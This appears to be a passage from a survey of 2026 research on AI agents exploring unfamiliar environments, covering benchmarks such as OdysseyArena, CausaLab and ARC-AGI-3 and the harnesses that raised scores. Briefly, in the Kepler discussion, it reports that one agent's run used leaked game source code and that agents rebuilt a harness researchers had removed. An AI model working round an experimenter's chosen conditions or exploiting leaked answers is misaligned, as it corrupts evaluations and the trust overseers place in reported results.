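JafariRaviz and colleagues also split the 48 queries among several independent runs and kept the best result. In theory this cannot beat the best possible single run, because one run could make all the same queries in sequence. It would also have the results of every earlier query, whereas the separate runs share no information.

It can still help a model that commits early. Let q(N) be the chance that one run with N queries succeeds. Splitting the queries among p runs is better if

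$$1-\big(1-q(N/p)\big)^p > q(N)$$

Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time with 12 queries but only 30% of the time with 48, because it spends most of the extra queries near its first idea. Splitting the 48 queries into four independent runs of 12 raises the chance of at least one success to 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). If every query instead added equally to the 30% chance, 12 queries would give a 7.5% chance, and four such runs would succeed at least once only 27% of the time, slightly less often than a single run of 48. The researchers prove that splitting helps whenever the chance of success is low enough and grows more slowly than the budget in the particular way they assume.

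With four runs, GPT-5's score on the tree task rose from 0.63 to 0.94, close to the baseline's 0.96, and GPT-5-nano's score on the hill task rose from 0.31 to 0.74. The paper's table includes exceptions, such as GPT-5's drop from 0.78 to 0.76 on the true-or-false task, although the paper describes the gains as consistent across all models and tasks. Separate runs also require a task that can be restarted, which is possible with a simulated curve but may not be with a customer's database.

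The other remedy was to replace the full record with a summary at regular intervals. For Qwen2.5-7B, the only model tested this way, six summaries per run raised the hill score from 0.33 to 0.62. With four summaries, the tree score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and the true-or-false score from 0.45 to 0.66. The summaries contained no new observations, but they included some analysis. On the hill task, they listed the queries in order of position, identified the unexplored gaps and included a question about whether the search was stuck. As with GPT-4's averages, a program that knew the task's structure did part of the exploration.

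### Environments with hidden rules

In these search tasks, the model knows what its actions do, but an agent often has to discover that too. *OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, February 2026) tested more than 15 models on four environments whose rules the agent has to infer. In one, the agent must turn on every light in a network where, for example, a switch may work only while another light is on. In the others, it trades shares, runs a power grid with hidden weather cycles, and installs software packages with undisclosed conflicts. It has 200 steps for the lights and 120 for each of the others.

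| Environment | People | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights, solved | 81.7% | 44.2% | 28.3% |
| Software packages, solved | 77.5% | 65.8% | 62.5% |
| Power grid, solved | 25.0% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| Share trading, profit | 92.6% | 67.7% | 17.3% |

On the lights task, the strongest models were nearly perfect when the prompt stated the rules, so they could plan a solution. Without the rules, they often failed to discover what they needed. Xu and colleagues then read 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, some of which had more than one fault. In 38, the model settled on a poor strategy without testing alternatives systematically. In 27 it overlooked evidence it had already gathered, in 13 it kept repeating useless actions, and in only two it planned poorly. The prompts kept past actions and results but left out the model's earlier reasoning, which may have contributed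 to the overlooked evidence.

*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (November 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the newest models to be given a task of this kind, in small mazes seen from above. The agent can turn, move forward, pick up or toggle an object, or declare that it has finished, but it isn't told what the objects do. A key opens a door of the same colour, as one might expect. A switch opens a distant gate, but only if the agent stands on the switch while toggling it.

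Three slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B, solved 6 of 150 episodes, and none of the 105 that contained a switch and a gate. In 38 of those, the agent stood on a working switch, one action away from opening the gate. GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of the 50 mazes and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7, including some that needed more than 75 actions. Neither model solved any of the 35 mazes with a switch.

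Both newer models treated the unfamiliar object like a familiar one. Astra tried to pick up switches 63 times and toggled gates 66 times to no effect, as if they were doors. It never toggled a switch while standing on it. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to pick up switches 108 times and toggled one once. Only two actions operate objects, so an agent that systematically tried each one beside the switch and on top of it would have found the answer within four trials.

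The study has several limitations. The mazes have only one unfamiliar mechanism, and no people tried them. The models saw the current state only as an image, along with three earlier images and a written list of past events. In preliminary runs on other mazes, removing the written description of the current state cut solved episodes from 27 to 5 out of 45. Explaining how every mechanism worked did not help in those runs (25 solved instead of 27), so ignorance of the switch may not have been the only obstacle. Late in 2026, new models also did far better on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, so the failure may not extend to hidden rules in general.

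### Experiments that look for causes

Models were much better at finding out how levers work when they got the results as text. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, April 2026) compared four models with 80 people from a 2018 experiment called OpenLock. Each room has seven levers and a locked door. In each attempt, the player moves two levers and then tries the door. Three sequences open it, and the player has 30 attempts to find them all. In some rooms, one lever releases three others, any of which unlocks the door. In others, any of three levers releases the same second lever, which unlocks the door.

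Seven levers allow 42 ordered pairs, so a player who tried them in random order without repeats would need about 32 attempts on average to find all three sequences. A player can do better by noticing which levers move. People found all three sequences 65% of the time and used 20.7 attempts on average. Gemini 3 Flash always succeeded and averaged 9.1 attempts. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed about 15.8, and DeepSeek-V3.2 needed about as many as people did.

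This shows that language models can sometimes explore well, though the environment is small and the text reports every lever that moves. With images alone, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 100% to 39% in the first kind of room and from 67% to 10% in the second, while Gemini 3 Flash still always succeeded.

People were better than the models at applying what they had learnt in one room to another. After solving one room, they needed 33% fewer attempts in a second room with the same causal structure but differently placed levers. The comparison is uneven because people had solved the earlier room, whereas the models were given its solutions in their prompts. With those solutions, Gemini 3 Flash needed 19% fewer attempts, and the changes for the other three models were not statistically significant. People also found their first solution in the new room significantly faster, but no model did.

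An agent can open a door without a complete account of what causes what. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) scored agents on both their predictions and the causal models behind them. Each episode uses a newly invented law linking properties of a crystal, such as its temperature and radiation, to its resonance frequency, so the agent cannot recall the law from text. The agent sees a few earlier measurements, changes properties of one crystal to observe the effects, and predicts the frequency of another. It must also state which properties affect which, and by how much.

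With six variables and only old measurements to learn from, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of episodes. The causal links it stated scored only 0.47, on a scale where 1 means it found every link and added no false ones. With both old measurements and its own experiments, it got 80% of predictions right, and its links scored 0.80. The two scores can differ because the agent only needs the equation for the frequency to make its prediction. It can see the other crystal's remaining properties, so it doesn't need to know how they affect one another.

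Results also depended on who chose the experiments. When GPT-5-mini received the results of a well-chosen series of experiments, its predictions in four-variable episodes improved from 48% to 90% correct, but it identified causal links less accurately. Agents did badly when they could run experiments but had no measurements to start from, presumably because they did not know which properties were worth changing.

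Agents typically stopped with about half of their experiments unused, even in successful runs, so stopping early was not in itself the mistake. Successful runs mostly ended with a theory that fitted the data, while failed runs ended with one that contradicted measurements the agent had already made. Yang and colleagues added a step in which the agent checks its theory against its data before answering, which raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy on four variables from 48% to 60%.

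### When to repeat a noisy experiment

Real measurements vary, so an experimenter must sometimes repeat one instead of trying something new. In October 2026, Karim and Keon studied this choice with simulated protein tests (*Explore or Confirm?*). A candidate is a string of four letters, and only 7% of the 160,000 possible strings work at all. The agent can take 60 measurements, each with an error of about 7%, and then names the candidate it thinks is best. The five models had no tools and no memory beyond the record in their prompts.

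The comparison program repeatedly measures its best candidate so far and uses its other measurements on candidates that differ from it by one letter. The table gives results for an artificial set of proteins, where the starting candidate has a value of 6.87 and the best possible one has a value of 8.76.

| | Measurements spent on repeats | Value of final choice |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
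| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Comparison program | 24% | 7.87 |

The models' gains over the starting candidate were 75% to 89% of the program's. This gap is modest, and it overstates the program's advantage because the researchers chose the program's number of repeats after seeing which worked best. On data from a real protein, GB1, the differences were much larger. DeepSeek's final candidate scored 0.84, against 6.09 for the program's. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 6.36, though its lead over the program is uncertain.

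DeepSeek tried an average of only 2.4 different candidates per GB1 run. It and the other models that repeated too much seem to have run out of new candidates to propose, because most of their suggestions were strings that do not work. When Karim and Keon gave these models a list of untried candidates, the models repeated less, and two of them made much better final choices on the real protein data. A summary of past readings changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated too little and often chose a winner based on a single lucky reading. Repeating its top candidates in the last round would have recovered only about a quarter of what it lost by choosing the wrong one.

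### Training agents to look around first

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) treated exploration as a skill that can be measured and trained. In May 2026 they put models into three text environments: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. The models had up to 100 steps and no task except to learn about their surroundings. The researchers had listed what there was to discover, such as rooms, important objects and things one can do with them. Coverage is the share of this list that a model finds.

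Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5% of the environment on average, GPT-4.1 covered 49.3%, and three small open-weight models covered 22% to 31%. Each model then wrote a summary to help another model, Qwen3-4B, carry out tasks in the same environment. Qwen3-4B's success rate rose by 8.6 points with Claude's summaries and by 2.0 points with GPT-4.1's, but fell slightly with those from the three small models, so an incomplete account of an environment can be worse than none. Claude's high coverage shows that it could explore thoroughly when told to, but not that it would choose to do so before starting a task.

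Ordinary reinforcement learning made exploration worse. After Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with rewards only for finished tasks, its coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8%. For Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 22.2% to 12.6%, and the model often stopped after about ten steps. This kind of training rewards an agent for finishing tasks quickly in familiar environments, but not for learning how to investigate new ones.

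They then mixed in some training in which coverage itself was the reward, with one exploration run for every five task runs. These are average success rates over the three environments:

| Model and training | Straight to the task | Exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% |
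| Qwen2.5-7B, tasks and exploration | 70.9% | 73.1% |

The extra steps an agent gets by exploring first did not help models trained only on tasks. The mixed training also helped models that went straight to the task. In failed attempts, it reduced the share of repeated actions from 63% to 25% and raised the rate of recovery from errors from 0% to 20%. When the researchers moved objects and changed some rules of the household, models with the mixed training lost less accuracy than those trained only on tasks.

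The gains are moderate, and the method requires somebody to list in advance what there is to discover. This is feasible in a simulated kitchen but not in an environment that its designers do not understand. Both trained models are also small, so it is unclear how much a frontier model would gain from the same training.

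## What do the scores on ARC-AGI-3 show?

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small video games that come with no stated rules or goal. It measures exploration indirectly, by how many actions a player needs to finish a game, so it doesn't need a list of things to discover, unlike the exploration tests of Ye and colleagues. The best models scored under 1% at launch, and one scored 100% eight months later. Both the models and their harnesses changed in that time.

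### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the games, describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action, such as pressing one of up to five keys or clicking on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes don't help. The designers meant the games to require four abilities: exploring to get information, building a model of how the game works, working out what the goal is, and planning how to reach it. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so a player needs only basic ideas about objects, shapes and physics.

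In a public game called LS20, the player walks across a board towards a goal. The goal opens only if a figure in the corner of the screen, the key, matches the goal's figure in shape, colour and orientation. Some floor tiles rotate the key or change its colour or shape. To discover this, the player has to step on one and notice the key change in the far corner. Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy and the later ones combine what the earlier ones introduced, so a player who passed level 2 with a wrong idea about a tile may get stuck on level 4.

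Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. This is what ARC Prize means when it says that people can solve 100% of the games, though many individuals can't solve them all. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that six people finished all seven levels of the public game VC33 and one finished none.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. The hidden games are harder, and the designers deliberately made them out-of-distribution relative to the public ones. Anyone building an agent can practise on the public games, so scores on the two sets are not comparable.

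### Twice the actions, a quarter of the score

If a typical successful person needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 1 for agents that beat the human figure. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. An unfinished level earns nothing. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on.

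In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. An agent that finishes all six with twice the human number of actions scores 25%. An agent that plays the first three as efficiently as people do and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%. A low score can therefore come from learning slowly or from getting stuck. The average human tester scores about 48%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

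Only actions in the game count toward the score, so an agent can think for any length of time or simulate moves in code without lowering it.

### Official scores from March to November

The official leaderboard uses hidden games only. These are some of the scores from 2026:

| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
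| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the Opus 5 score from its *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the September scores from its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the GPT-6.2 Astra results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and gives the Fable 5.2 result in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

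The two harnesses differ in what information is available to the model from earlier steps. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning from earlier steps and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

### What memory changed

In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished commercial video games, did so badly on these small puzzles. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It kept Sol's past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so Sol had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also started deleting the oldest moves.

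OpenAI then ran Sol on the public games, keeping the model's reasoning and condensing older material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

GPT-6 Astra shows a larger effect on the hidden games. At medium reasoning effort it scored 38.6% with the Standard harness and 98.4% with the Provider Adapter, so memory added about 60 points. Raising the effort to the maximum increased the score with the Standard harness to 62.7%, but effort made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. A model that has to reconstruct the game on every turn presumably benefits from thinking longer each time.

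Memory was not enough for earlier models. Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, which was still below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. Scores with the official harness also rose steeply between July and November, so the models themselves improved a great deal.

The foundation had argued in March against counting scores achieved with special harnesses, because a harness can contain its designers' own solutions. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but on another game the score stayed at zero. This objection applies only weakly to the Provider Adapter, which contains nothing about the games. OpenAI uses the same two settings in its ordinary products.

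### Writing the rules as a program

Memory helps only if the agent stores something useful in it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a harness in which the model writes its theory of the game as a program that predicts the next screen from the current screen and an action. The harness tests the program on every action taken so far and lists its wrong predictions, and the model revises the program. The model can then search for a plan inside the program without using any game actions. When it carries out the plan, the harness compares each result with the prediction and stops at the first mismatch. In LS20, for example, a program that lacks the rule for colour tiles predicts that the key will stay orange. When the key turns blue, the harness stops the plan, and the model has a specific error to explain.

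On the public games, the Schema harness raised Claude Fable 5's score from 58.7% with Claude Code to 99.2%, and Fable 5 used 57% as many actions as the human baseline. Claude Code already lets a model keep notes and run programs, so the gain came from something other than those abilities.

To find out what, Zeng and colleagues removed one part at a time, using an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten longest games:

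| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9% |
| No check against past actions | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check while acting | 52.4% |

Removing the check during play did the most harm. In one level of LS20, the player has limited energy and each refuelling station works only once. Without the check, the model acted as if stations could be reused, continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, and ran out of energy at an empty station. Across the ten games, 58% of the actions taken without the check came after a prediction in the same plan had failed. Models also commonly overlooked contrary evidence in failed runs of OdysseyArena.

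The program is a world model in a stricter sense than the theorems on general agents require, because anyone can read its code.

Newer models do some of this without special instructions. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote game mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game's state and plan moves. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The 96% must come from runs with the Provider Adapter, because a model that efficient would score far above 62.7%. Claude Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

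Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati's *Tycho* (2026) measured how much an explicit program still helps. The GPT-6.2 models built one and planned with it on their own, but used only 2 to 6% fewer actions than without it. Claude models built one only when the harness scheduled it, and then used 6 to 14% fewer actions at about three times the cost.

### Perfect scores on the public games

Several other systems have reached 100% on the public games. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) did so with Claude Opus 5 and a harness that also tests programs against past observations. NVIDIA also reported 100% for AVO, which ran on Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, according to a comparison in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026).

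Scores on the public games are weak evidence of how well an agent would handle new environments. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts self-reported results on these games without verifying them, and ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. Wu found that one of Kepler's perfect runs was invalid because the games' source code had leaked to the agent. In another test, Wu removed the harness for comparison, but the agents rebuilt it.

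In *Explore Before You Solve*, Liew (2026) goes further and claims that simple tricks are enough for all 25 public games, including ten that need only one blind action. Liew can hardly mean that these tricks finish the games, since each game has at least six levels.

### Small models with a time limit

The foundation also runs a competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, which tests agents on hidden games under much stricter conditions. Each agent gets nine hours on one graphics processor without internet access, so it has to use a fairly small open-weight model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* lists a prize of $700,000 for the first eligible agent to score 100%.

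The Duck, by Tufa Labs, won the first round in June. It turns the game state into variables and lets a 27-billion-parameter model explore them by writing Python. ARC Prize (2026) reports that hand-made tools made the model play worse and that the team got its gains from better models and from showing the board as an image. The Duck scored only 1.21% on the hidden games. By November, Banwait's system had reached 16.53% with a newer model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Another team using that model had reached 34.38% in its best of nine runs; the nine averaged 29.4%.

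Banwait's system also finished 143 of the 183 public levels, with an average efficiency score of 59.4%. The drop to 16.53% on the hidden games may be partly due to their unfamiliar rules. But the two averages weight levels differently, and the system has to play more games in about the same time on the hidden run.

*Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), by the team that scored 34.38%, compares recordings of people and the team's model playing LS20. In one run, the model stepped on the tile that turns the key, saw a flash, and concluded that it had collected the tile. It then walked to the goal, which opened because the key happened to match. This success was consistent with both the right theory and the wrong one, and the model corrected itself only later. Nine of 18 people turned the key a second time before going to the goal, as did the model in one of four comparable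 runs. In one of the human recordings, the second turn undid a match the person already had. These numbers are too small to establish a difference, and people may have stepped on the tile again for reasons other than testing it.

Aioanei and colleagues trained the model to test its rules more. It then checked far more often but finished fewer new levels within the same time limit. Telling it to check didn't help either. At one point in a game called R11L, the model chose the same next step as a successful run in 15 of 16 tries when given the missing fact, in 3 of 16 when advised to check, and in about half when given neither.

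They also found that such a fix is easy to overrate. When they restored four failed games to a point before the failure and let the model continue without help, it completed the level in 19 of 40 attempts.

### Exploring, seeing or guessing well

GPT-6 Astra's jump from 62.7% to 99.9% suggests that it could explore once it could remember what it had found. This is strong evidence that language models can explore an unfamiliar environment efficiently. The games were hidden, so the model could not have memorised solutions. Random play would rarely succeed, because the foundation accepted a level only if a random player would solve it at most about once in 10,000 attempts.

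It is less clear how far the ability extends beyond games of this type. Zeng and colleagues note that models whose training data end before the benchmark's release score at most 30% with the official harness. Later models may have trained on the public games or on imitations of them, as probably happened with ARC-AGI-2. Such training could teach a model what sort of rules to expect in a hidden game, though not the rules themselves. GPT-6 Astra also never worked out the floor switches in the mazes of the previous section, but this may again have been because of limited memory rather than the unfamiliar format.

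Banwait argues that perception matters more than planning in ARC-AGI-3. On the first level of LS20, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed after 200 to 300 actions when it received the board as a grid of numbers. With a picture it needed 12 to 24 actions, and with a picture, a description of the layout and the ability to run code it needed six. People need about ten. Each condition had a single run, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap between the grid and the picture is large. Perception can't fully explain the scores, because OpenAI nearly tripled Sol's score while still giving it every board as text.

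Banwait also points out that the squared score heavily penalises exploration. If people need 20 actions for a level and an agent takes ten extra actions to confirm a rule, its score drops to 44%. However, the people who set the baseline were also seeing the game for the first time, so their 20 actions include exploration. The score reasonably penalises an agent for needing more experiments than a person, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that chose a good experiment from one that guessed the rule correctly because the game resembled others it knew. Based on think-aloud recordings of 64 people playing the public games, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the next benchmarks include games where familiar expectations are wrong.

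The games are also small. MazeBench, a three-dimensional world with 256 connected rooms and 100 gems, takes much longer to explore. In 36 hours, GPT-6 Astra with Schema found 33 gems, slightly more than the median of 29 among the 50 best human players, but it visited only 139 of the 256 rooms.

Finally, the games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. One trial is enough to show what an action does in a given state, as with the lamp and its two switches, and a mistake wastes only a few moves. Schema's main test, that a program must reproduce every past observation, depends on this determinism. With noisy measurements, as in the simulated protein tests, even a correct program would fail that test, and the agent would have to judge which mismatches were noise and which were worth another experiment.
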